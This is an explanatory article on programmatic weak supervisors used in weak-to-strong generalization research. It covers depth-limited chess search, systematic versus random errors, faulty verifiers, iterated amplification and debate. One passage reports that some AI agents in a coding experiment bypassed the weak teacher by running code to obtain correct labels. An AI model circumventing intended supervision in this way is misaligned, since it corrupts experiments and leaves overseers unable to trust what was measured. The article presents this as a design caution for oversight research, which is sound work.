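# Programmatic weak supervisors with tunable competence limits

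## What is a programmatic weak supervisor, and what is it used to test?

A programmatic weak supervisor is a deliberately limited computer program whose labels or grades train a more capable machine-learning model. For example, a chess program that looks only two moves ahead could choose a move in each of ten thousand endgame positions, and a fair number of its choices would be mistakes. A language model, called the student, then trains on those choices. The student may learn to play endgames well, or it may learn to imitate the program, including its mistakes. Playing endgames well is the intended task, meaning what the experimenter wants the labels to teach.

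An experimenter can tell these outcomes apart by checking the student's answers against correct ones computed by an exact method, called the ground truth. For chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, exhaustive tables record whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play. The student never sees the ground truth in training, so the experimenter can use it to test the student at the end. The experimenter also uses it to measure how often the supervisor errs and on which positions, and can then adjust the supervisor's competence limit (here, the depth of two moves) until the supervisor is as weak as the experiment requires.

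Researchers deliberately build poor teachers to study a problem in AI safety. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that models already write so much code that the company expects this largely theoretical problem to become practical before long.

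Researchers cannot yet study the supervision of superhuman systems directly, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its announcement of the work by Burns and colleagues. Even if such systems existed, researchers would struggle to tell whether training had succeeded, because ground truth is inherently hard to get for the tasks that people supervise unreliably, as Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) observe in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. An experiment therefore needs a slightly artificial combination of a task with known answers and a supervisor who still gets many of them wrong.

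One earlier design, "sandwiching", uses real people as supervisors. Bowman, Hyun, Perez and colleagues took it up in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022). Researchers pick a task at which a model already beats the typical person but not the expert. Non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably without the experts' help. This design keeps human error in the experiment, but every trial takes people's time, and repeating it with a slightly weaker or stronger supervisor requires finding different people.

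### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisors with a small language model. Programmatic supervisors derive from this set-up, which has three steps.

1. The experimenters fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth for some task, then have it predict the answers to a fresh set of examples. Its predictions, mistakes and all, become the weak labels.
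2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on ground truth. The performance of this copy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have done with a perfect teacher.

Training pushes the student to reproduce its supervisor's answers, so it is not obvious that the student should ever beat the supervisor. Researchers hope that a large pretrained model already represents the task in some form, so the labels only need to show it which task to perform. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, explains this in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the weak model's flawed heuristics than for the truth, because the heuristics fit them exactly. But the student starts with a higher prior on the truth, and with limited training that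 prior can outweigh the evidence from the labels.

To score the outcome, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are scores against ground truth on examples held out from training. In a side experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a linear classifier built on the internal features of DINO, a newer vision model. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on the true ones. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore gained 7.6 points over AlexNet (64.2 − 56.6) out of a possible 18.3 (74.9 − 56.6), which is a PGR of 41.5%.

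A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with true ones, and 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. PGR can mislead because it is relative to each student's own ceiling. A smaller DINO model in the same experiment reached only 60.7%, yet its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. EleutherAI also points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would score 0, so a good score depends on the student being somewhat bad at imitating its supervisor, even though it is trained to do so.

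### What the small supervisors achieved

The best-known result comes from fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2, a model four years older. Burns and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the performance gap across 22 language datasets, which covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label, raised this to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's summary, the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The extra term helped most with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where plain fine-tuning had a median PGR of only about 25%.

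Results were weaker on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which of several ChatGPT responses a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The preference task deserves more weight than most retellings give it, because it is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants.

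EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect, finding a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover, with a half-billion-parameter model supervising one of eight billion. The size of the effect has changed considerably since 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues worked with two small Qwen models on a chat-preference dataset. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system produced no significant improvement, and Wen and colleagues observe that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they had worked with.

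*Trust Functions* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method. It trains a predictor of whether each weak label is correct and discards the doubtful labels. Training on the remaining labels matches or sometimes exceeds training on ground truth, including in strategy games. However, the predictor reads the weak model's internal activations, which aren't available for a human supervisor. Nearly closing the gap for one small model's mistakes may also be weak evidence of how well a method would work with a supervisor that makes different kinds of mistakes.

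### Two differences from the real case

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment is probably too easy. One is that future models may imitate their supervisors more readily. A model trained on an enormous body of human writing will likely be very good at predicting what people think and say, so it could quickly learn to answer as the human rater would. GPT-4 had no comparable reason to have learned what mistakes a much smaller language model makes.

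The other difference is that today's models are pretrained on human-level work, which includes, at least indirectly, good answers to many of the test questions, such as simple science questions. The weak labels then only have to bring out an ability that people display in the training text. A superhuman ability might not appear in that text at all, which might make it harder to bring out. The image experiment is some evidence that the effect does not depend entirely on this leakage, since DINO learned its features from unlabeled images and the student still recovered 41.5% of the gap. However, it is one small experiment on a task that people do easily.

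Using a program as the supervisor helps experimenters study imitation, because they can deliberately make its errors easy to copy by having them follow a one-line rule. It helps less with leakage. The web is full of chess games and commentary, and a student trained on them has seen examples of human-level work regardless of which program supplies its labels. A newly invented game would be a cleaner test.

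### Replacing the model with a program

The main advantage of a programmatic supervisor is that its errors are known. When a small language model supervises, its mistakes come from whatever it failed to learn, and nobody has a list of them. Burns and colleagues describe their setting as a hard case of correcting for an unknown bias. Knowing the error rate is not enough, because synthetic labels in the same paper that were equally accurate but wrong in different places produced very different students. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen for a simplified class of linear students. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The result depends on whether most of the supervisors' error falls within the patterns the student can represent, because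 the student filters out error that falls outside them.

A program also produces exactly the same output each time it runs with the same random seed, and the experimenter can adjust its competence with a setting. Making a small language model weaker usually means choosing a smaller one, which changes both how many errors it makes and what kind. With a program, the experimenter can often change one without the other, while keeping the student, the questions and the training procedure the same.

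The likely drawback of programmatic weak supervisors is that their errors are unrealistic. Burns and colleagues remark that it is trivial to pick errors from which students recover well, such as random noise, but that these are very unlike the human errors that matter. A separate empirical literature examines how closely weakened game programs resemble human players. Requiring computable answers also restricts the tasks to things like games, arithmetic and code that comes with tests, and it may let the AI under test compute the answers itself. On the coding task of Wen and colleagues, some of the AI agents bypassed the weak teacher by writing tests and running the code to get the correct labels. Where an exact method exists, the experimenter has to make sure that nothing under test can run it.

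The most important thing to know about a supervisor's errors is whether they are random or systematic. Suppose two teaching assistants mark arithmetic homework, and each gets one mark in ten wrong. The first is tired and makes mistakes at random. Pupils can't exploit these mistakes, so the best way to get high marks from her is still to get the sums right. The second gives full marks to any page of neat working, even if the answer is wrong. Pupils may discover that neat working is enough, and some will stop checking their sums.

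Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, formally define an error as random if, given the true answer, its probability does not depend on the question or the student's response. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. The term also covers errors that recur on a recognisable type of question. A marker who fails right answers more often than she passes wrong ones still errs at random if her error rate depends only on whether the answer is right. Ye and colleagues expect small models and hurried people to make mostly systematic errors on complex writing tasks, because those errors come from faulty reasoning or social bias. If they are right, a supervisor that makes only random errors is the easy case.

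Programmatic supervisors fall into four families, which differ in the source of their weakness. A truncated search is a look-ahead procedure, like the chess program's, that stops at a fixed depth, number of positions or time and uses a rough estimate for everything beyond. A second family works from incomplete rules, too little computation or a partial view of the problem. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), for example, a labeller built from simple heuristics about surface features wrongly ranked a longer, more detailed response above a concise one. A noisy oracle has the true answers and changes each with a set probability. A faulty verifier accepts or rejects what the student produces instead of supplying answers, and its verdict is the reward in reinforcement learning.

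A verifier can accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative), and either error may be random or systematic. A set of software tests with a gap makes a systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that such a set will pass the same wrong program on every attempt, whereas studies of noise generally redraw the error each time.

Some of the four families have been studied more than others. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and related rewards, many of which train language models against them. For truncated search, no published study appears to have trained a pretrained language model on a depth-limited program's labels to test whether the model copies the program's errors.

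## How is a search cut short to give a supervisor of chosen strength?

In a two-player game with no hidden information, a program can find the best move by trying every legal move, every reply, and so on until the game ends. This is practical for noughts and crosses, which has at most 362,880 lines of play, but not for chess. Lai (2015), in *Giraffe*, estimates the size of the full game tree for chess at about 10^123, since a player has around 35 legal moves per turn and a game lasts around 80 turns.

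Chess programs therefore stop searching early. The standard method, depth-limited minimax, looks ahead a fixed number of moves, where a move is one turn by one player, and gives each position at that depth a rough score. It then passes the scores back to the current position, assuming that both players always choose what is best for themselves. In the version below, every score is from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is.

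```
search(position, d):
    if the game is over: return the result
    if d = 0: return rough_score(position)
    best = -infinity
    for each legal move m:
        value = -search(position after m, d - 1)
        if value > best: best = value
    return best
```

The minus sign is there because a position worth +3 to one player is worth −3 to the other. The supervisor's label is the first move that leads to the highest value. A simple scoring rule counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total.

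Suppose material is level and White is choosing between capturing a pawn with the queen and retreating the queen.

| White's move | Score at depth 1 | Black's possible replies | Score at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | Recapture the queen (−8) or move the king (+1) | −8 |
| Queen retreats | 0 | Move a rook (0) or lose a knight (+3) | 0 |

At depth 1 the search ends right after White's move, so the capture scores best and becomes the label. At depth 2 the search includes Black's replies. Black would recapture, and White would have won a pawn but lost a queen, so the retreat now scores better. If White could then take the recapturing pawn, a depth-3 search would raise the capture's score to −7, but it would still choose the retreat.

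### The settings

The most obvious setting is depth. Each extra move multiplies the work by about 35, from 35 final positions at depth 1 to 1,225 at depth 2 and about 1.5 million at depth 4. Most programs save time with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. Lai notes that in the best case this lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time with no loss of information, so at a fixed depth pruning only makes the supervisor faster. People who generate training data for game programs already adjust the search depth. nodchip's *shogi_hao_depth9* contains shogi (Japanese chess) positions generated with a search of depth 9, and *Stockfish NNUE*, an early guide to training chess networks, leaves the depth for the user to set.

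Changing the depth by one can also change the kind of mistake the supervisor makes. At depths 1 and 3 the supervisor moves last, so the search leaves out the opponent's reply to a capture on that move, and the capture looks better than it is. At depth 2 the opponent moves last. An experimenter who mainly wants to change the number of mistakes would do better to raise the depth by two.

Another option is to stop the search after a fixed number of positions. The public chess training set *chessmodel data* used the open-source program Stockfish as its teacher, with a limit of 10,000 positions per decision. Such a supervisor looks further ahead in an endgame with few pieces than in a crowded middlegame, so its mistakes should be concentrated in positions with many legal moves.

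A time limit works similarly, but it makes the labels depend on the hardware. The labels can also contain accidental errors. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to score each legal move. They did not clear its stored results between moves, so its scores were less accurate for the moves it examined first. Limiting positions instead of time would not have prevented this systematic error.

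Monte Carlo tree search replaces the fixed depth with a number of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not visited before. The program estimates the value of that position, with a scoring rule, a neural network or random play to the end of the game. It then averages the estimate into the record of every position along the path. In the most common variant, each step of a simulation takes the move with the largest value of

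Q + c·√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, n is how often simulations have tried it, N is how often they have visited the current position, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves with few tries, so a higher c spreads the simulations more evenly.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured how a chess network's Elo rating rises with the number of simulations it runs per move. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%. The network rated 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Changing the number of simulations can therefore change the rating by about 1,600 points, and most of the gain comes from the first 1,000 simulations. Braun counts simulations instead of seconds so that the budget does not depend on the machine.

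Because Monte Carlo search averages results, it makes mistakes in different positions from minimax. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes earlier work on "shallow traps", positions in which the opponent has a short forced win. Minimax always finds the trap if it searches deep enough. Monte Carlo search tends to misjudge these positions because it can average the one refutation with many harmless replies. A minimax supervisor and a Monte Carlo supervisor of equal strength could therefore teach different mistakes.

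The scoring rule is set separately from the depth. At the same depth, a program that only counts pieces will be too reluctant to give them up, and one with a cruder or better rule will make different mistakes. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (Tan and Watkinson Medina, 2024) started with a Chinese-chess program that gave each piece a value depending on its square and regularly fell into opening traps in which the opponent sacrifices four pawns for a mating attack. But even with a bad rule, deeper search helps. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal and Martin Smith showed in 1994 that it improves play in chess even when the final scores are random numbers. A likely reason is that the best of many random numbers tends to be higher than the best of a few, so the search favours positions with plenty of options. An experimenter who wants a very weak supervisor may therefore need to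 reduce the depth as well as use a worse rule.

Finally, the supervisor can choose at random among moves with similar scores. *chessmodel data* used a "temperature" of 0.15 for its teacher, a number that controls how often a program departs from its top choice. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated some of their chess positions by searching ten moves deep and then picking one of the three best moves at random. The third-best move may be nearly as good as the best, or it may lose a queen. Restricting the choice to moves within, say, a fifth of a pawn of the best would add variety while avoiding blunders that the search had already ruled out. The extra mistakes are less predictable than those of the search itself, since the supervisor may give different labels for the same position.

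### Where the errors fall

The mistake in the queen example is due to the horizon effect, which Hans Berliner named in 1973. The search stops at a boundary, the horizon, and the scores don't reflect anything beyond it. Lai points out that searching deeper cannot eliminate the problem, because a search of any depth has a horizon.

The effect can also make a program delay a loss instead of avoiding it. Suppose a bishop is trapped and the opponent will capture it in four moves. The program can sacrifice a pawn with a threat that the opponent must answer, which pushes the capture past the horizon. The search then shows a loss of one pawn instead of three, so the program gives up the pawn. It may do the same on the next turn, and it still loses the bishop.

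Most chess programs reduce the problem with a quiescence search. When they reach the depth limit, they continue with captures and a few other forcing moves until the position is quiet, and only then apply the scoring rule. Lai reports that programmers disagree about which moves to include, since too many slow the search and too few leave part of the problem unsolved. Quiescence search is a useful setting for a weak supervisor because turning it off makes the supervisor overlook simple recaptures. The errors that remain when it is on are subtler, such as missing a slow attack on the king.

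An invented example with 1,000 positions, each with one correct move, shows how these errors are distributed. A search of depth 1 finds the correct move in 600 of them. Another 200 need up to depth 3, 120 need up to depth 5, and the last 80 need more. In this example, the supervisor gets a position wrong whenever its search is too shallow.

| Supervisor's depth | Accuracy | Errors in the 600 | Errors in the 200 | Errors in the 120 | Errors in the 80 |
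|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 120 | 80 |
| 5 | 92% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

At depth 3 the supervisor makes 200 errors, all of them on the 200 deepest positions. A noisy oracle with a 20% error rate would also make about 200 errors, but on average 120 of those would fall on the easiest positions and only 40 on the deepest 200. Because the noisy oracle still labels most of the deepest positions correctly, its student gets correct examples to learn from. The depth-3 supervisor's student gets no correct labels for those positions, so it can learn to play them well only by generalising from easier ones or by drawing on what it knew before.

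A student that perfectly imitates a depth-5 supervisor scores 92%, while one that has mastered the task scores 100%. They differ on only 80 positions in 1,000, so a small random test set would barely tell them apart. A test set made up mostly of deep positions would work better.

A sensible scoring rule will often pick the right move on undecided positions without being able to prove it, so the assumption that the supervisor always fails on them is too harsh. If the rule picked correctly half the time, accuracy at depth 3 would be 90% instead of 80%. The remaining errors would still have a pattern, because the label on these positions is whichever move the rule scores highest. With a piece-counting rule, that is usually a move that captures material, a habit a student could easily learn to copy.

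### When deeper search chooses worse

In some games, deeper search can make a program's choices less accurate, an effect known as game-tree pathology. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in an infinite class of games, deeper search makes the choice increasingly random, as long as the search does not reach the end of the game. In these games, every position where the choice matters has m good moves and n bad ones, and the scoring rule's errors are independent from one position to the next. As depth increases, the probability of choosing a good move approaches m/(m + n), the chance of picking one at random, which is one half when there is one good move and one bad move. Deeper search makes it more likely that all the moves receive the same value, so the program has to choose among them at random.

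Most real games seem to escape this because neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player who is a rook ahead will usually be a rook ahead one move later, so the errors in the scores are not independent. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise later research that found pathology to be worst in games with many legal moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and a scoring rule with few distinct values. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, also links pathology to where in the tree the scoring rule recognises wins. A program behaved pathologically when its rule recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and the problem disappeared when the rule recognised them at various levels.

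Pathology does occur in parts of real games, although Nau did not expect it in chess or draughts. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The endgame results are awkward for anyone building a weak supervisor, because the ground truth for chess comes from exhaustive tables of endgames.

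Monte Carlo search can also choose worse moves when given a larger budget. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which they could set the "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one throws away a win. They ran the search with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games for each combination of settings. When the critical rate was 1, so that every other move was a blunder, larger budgets led to worse choices regardless of the other settings. At 0.9 this happened mainly when there were many legal moves and the search spread its simulations widely. At 0.5 it almost never happened. They also proved that with a critical rate of 1 and a large enough value of c, choices get worse even if the program evaluates every position perfectly, because averaging makes winning and losing moves harder to tell apart.

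Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled have a critical rate above 0.9. This may be less worrying than a similar rate in the artificial games, where the rate is constant, because in chess it varies from position to position. Braun's network became stronger at full games of chess with every increase in simulations. Nguyen and Ramanujan sensibly recommend plotting performance against search effort before relying on the relationship. This takes little effort when ground truth is available, and the test should use the same kinds of positions as the experiment.

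### Networks that learned from a search

Programmers have for years trained neural networks on the output of searches, usually to build stronger programs. Their results are relevant to weak supervision only if the student can be compared fairly with the search that labelled its data. This is difficult mainly because many of these students also search when they play, so a win over the old program may come more from the search than from what the student learned.

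In 2020, for example, Stockfish's developers replaced the hand-written rule that scored positions at the end of its search with a small network called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The new version beat the old one by about 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games and 89 over 40,000 slower ones. But both versions searched, and the new one used its network only at the end of a full search. *Chess AI* (2021) describes the network as a "search depth multiplier". If a network could perfectly reproduce the result of an 8-move search, then using it at the end of a 10-move search would be roughly like searching 18 moves deep. A network that imitated its training search well would therefore be expected to produce such a gain, so the gain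 does not show that the network alone plays better than that search.

The same problem affects the Chinese-chess program of Tan and Watkinson Medina. They trained a 0.6-megabyte network on scores from the simple rule described above, and the program won 65% of its games against the version with the original rule, a gain of about 100 Elo. Both versions searched, but the labels came from the rule, so the student appears to have beaten its teacher. This is puzzling, because an exact copy of the rule would play exactly like it. Their filtering of the data may explain the gain. They dropped positions with a check, and positions where the rule's score differed by more than 0.6 of a pawn from a quiescence search or 0.7 from an ordinary search. This removed many of the positions on which the rule was most obviously wrong. They report that including such positions badly damaged training, but they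 did not test whether the filter accounts for the gain.

Maesumi (2020), in *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead*, trained a network on labels from Stockfish at depth 12 and then gave it a 5-move search. In 83% of 500 sampled positions, its move was as strong as the one Stockfish chose at depth 23. That is impressive for such a short search, but Maesumi did not compare the student with the depth-12 search that labelled its data.

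Ruoss and colleagues removed the student's search. They had Stockfish score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, then trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to predict the scores. To play, the student scores each legal move once and picks the highest. The largest student, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,299 in a tournament where its teacher reached 2,711. With that rating gap, the student would score about 9% against the teacher. It solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the teacher. In games against people and other programs, the student played Stockfish's choice when its own top five moves all looked almost certain to win and Stockfish agreed.

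The student did not beat its supervisor, but the comparison is unfair to the student because only the supervisor searched. Ruoss and colleagues think a student trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher. Their networks also learned chess entirely from the teacher's labels, without the pretraining that Burns and colleagues' students had, so they had much less basis for departing from those labels.

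One of their side experiments comes close to varying a supervisor's competence limit. They trained 9-million-parameter students on labels from Stockfish with 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds per evaluation. The students solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles respectively, so giving the teacher ten times as long to search did not improve the students. Even with 0.05 seconds, the teacher was far better than the students, which were probably limited by their own size and training. To learn about weak supervision, an experimenter would have to cut the search until the teacher was worse than the student could become.

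A student may also fall short because imitating a search is poor training for playing without one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) studies a strong Leela Chess Zero network trained to predict how often a Monte Carlo search visited each move, and gives two reasons for this mismatch. First, visit counts are only a noisy guide to the move that gives a player without search the best chance of winning. For instance, a sharp sacrifice may be right only for a player who can calculate what follows. Second, the training games contain positions that a searching player reaches, but a weaker student soon gets into positions that those games rarely cover. In a weak-supervision experiment, an experimenter could mistake either problem for copied errors.

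Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play against itself without search and rewarding it for winning. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. After about two thousand training steps, it solved 94.9% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength was equal to or slightly above the original's. Neither version searched, so the comparison is a fair test of what the extra training added, but it does not show that the student became stronger than the search. The improvement also came from game results rather than better use of the labels. Another version, trained on puzzles alone, made the largest gains on tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points, so puzzle accuracy is a risky substitute for playing strength when judging a student. Miłosz and colleagues also warn against calling such networks "grandmaster" level, as Ruoss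 and colleagues did based on a 2,895 rating against people in online blitz games.

A student network can surpass the searches that taught it if it becomes part of the next search. In expert iteration, the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, a network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network trains on those moves before guiding a new search. Braun's network started from random play and learned in this way from searches of 300 to 800 simulations. At the end it rated 1,658 on its own, about 800 points below the same network with only 100 simulations, so without search the student was still much weaker than its current teacher. Expert iteration is a poor model of weak supervision because the teacher improves along with the student. An experimenter who wants a fixed competence limit has to freeze the network inside the search.

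Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained pretrained language models on labels produced by search. They first trained game-playing networks by expert iteration, froze them, and ran 50 simulations at each selected position. They then turned each search into a written explanation of the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this material raised its win rate on games outside the training set from 15% to 45%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The model had no access to search when it played, so the improvement reflects what it learned. But neither figure compares the model with its teacher, and the researchers aimed to make the teacher as good as possible. They replayed every line to confirm that the moves were legal and the stated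 outcomes correct, but a legal line can still begin with a bad move. Their method could be used to test weak supervision if the 50 simulations were cut to a handful and the games were small enough to solve exactly, so that each of the teacher's mistakes was known.

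## How can fixed rules, limited computation or a limited view make a supervisor weak?

Search suits tasks where a program can try out moves and look ahead. On other tasks, an experimenter can weaken a supervisor by leaving out some of its rules, limiting how many steps it takes, or hiding part of the problem from it.

### A checker that stops early

Suppose the task is to sort ten numbers into ascending order. A complete checker compares each number with the next, which takes nine comparisons, and accepts the list if every pair is in order. An experimenter can weaken the checker by limiting it to the first three pairs. If a list has exactly one pair out of order, at a random position, the weakened checker misses it 67% of the time (6 times in 9). When the checker inspects the first k pairs, the miss rate is (9 − k)/9, so each extra pair lowers the rate by 11 percentage points, to 44% with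 five pairs and zero with nine.

All of this checker's errors are false positives, because a sorted list has no out-of-order pair for it to reject. The errors are also systematic, because they occur only when the first four numbers are in order and the fault comes later. A student trained on the verdicts could learn to tell sorted lists from unsorted ones, or to check only the first four numbers. Testing it on lists that go out of order only after the fourth number would distinguish the two, since a student that copied the checker would accept them all.

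The experimenter can also change the pattern of errors without changing the error rate. If the checker picked three pairs at random for each list, it would still miss 67% of single faults. But it would be equally likely to miss a fault at any position, so the student would have no simple rule to copy.

The miss rate depends on the lists as well as the checker. With two faults at random positions, it falls to 42%. In a thoroughly shuffled list, the first four numbers are in order with probability 1/24, so the checker misses about 4% of these lists. An experimenter who tested it only on shuffled lists would think it nearly perfect. But it would miss far more of the errors made by a student that had almost learned to sort, and it would catch none of the errors made by one that sorted only the first four numbers. This matters most when the verdicts serve as rewards.

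Rules can also cover one part of a goal and leave out the rest. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) simulated a human overseer in a grid world with patches of lava. When the overseer intervened, it chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava, without knowing where the agent was trying to go. The agent learned to ask for help near lava and finished its task without entering any. The overseer's ignorance did little harm here, probably because the agent already knew how to reach the goal.

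### An expert that splits questions

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) limited the number of steps their supervisor could take. The supervisor was a hard-coded algorithm that stood in for a human expert. It could split a question into smaller ones and combine the answers, but the student had to answer the smaller ones. They call this method iterated amplification.

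One of their five tasks is to find where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of a permutation. The permutation is a rule that sends each of 64 items to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. For 13 applications, the expert asks the student where the item is after 6, then where that item goes after 6 more. The expert looks up the last application itself. The researchers call these lookups primitive questions, and they always return the correct answer.

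| Task | Question | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where is an item after k applications? | Do half of them, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable that depends on earlier ones? | Find the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Labelled trees | Which label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
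| Shortest path | How far is it between two points in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the path, then ask the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard sum | What is the total of a function over all strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

Four processes run at the same time during training.

1. The expert answers sampled questions with the student's help, and the program records each subquestion and final answer.
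2. A second network learns to imitate the expert's decisions.
3. This imitator answers many more questions, again with the student's help.
4. The student trains on the imitator's answers.

The student's answers are random at first, but the expert can handle two or three applications of a permutation with lookups alone, so the student soon learns those. The expert can then use the student's answers to handle four to seven applications, and so on for higher numbers. The researchers also started with problems of size 8 and increased the size whenever the student matched at least 85% of its training answers.

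To measure success, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of student on ground truth. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, but needed about twice as much computation per question. It called the expert at most 24,000 times, while the ground-truth students needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification saves the expert's time, but its student still learned from a very large number of answers that the imitator produced.

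The student came close to what weak-to-strong experiments call its strong ceiling, with a supervisor that could do very little alone. But the supervisor improved along with the student, as in expert iteration. The student's own mistakes also get into its training data. If it answers 95% of the smaller questions correctly and a larger question depends on two of them, both will be right only about 90% of the time.

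The researchers list several simplifications. A program split the questions, so the results do not show whether people can split real questions well, or whether a network could learn people's messier methods. The tasks had computable answers, whereas the method is meant for tasks that don't. The student learned by copying answers, but many applications would probably need training with rewards. The training questions also had to cover every subquestion the expert might ask, which was easy to arrange in these tasks but may not be in others.

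They did not test an expert with a faulty rule. Suppose the expert skipped the extra lookup for odd numbers and treated 13 applications as two lots of 6, 6 as two lots of 3, and 3 as two lots of 1. The student would learn to apply the permutation 8 times when asked for 13. Of the 62 numbers from 2 to 63, only the five powers of two would reliably give correct answers. A small gap in the rules could therefore do far more damage than a strict limit on steps.

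### A judge that sees a few pixels

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge decides which wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tried this in *AI safety via debate* with a judge that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit.

The judge was a small neural network, trained to name the digit in a picture from six randomly chosen pixels with ink in them, or from four in a second version, and then kept fixed. Both debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel. They couldn't lie about a pixel's value, but they could choose a misleading pixel. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely.

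| Pixels | Random pixels, ten possible digits | Debate, ten possible digits | Debate, two claimed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The usually quoted rise in the judge's accuracy, from 59.4% to 88.9%, overstates the effect of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits without debate and between two with it. The middle column gives a fairer comparison, because there the judge considered all ten digits. The liar didn't have to commit to a particular lie and won if the judge named any wrong digit. Debate still raised accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The two-digit version was demanding in another way, since the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about each picture.

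The debaters chose their pixels with Monte Carlo tree search rather than learning to debate. They used 10,000 simulations per move and had full access to the judge. The experiment therefore measures how well a limited judge performs against strong debaters, but not what a student would learn from the judge's verdicts.

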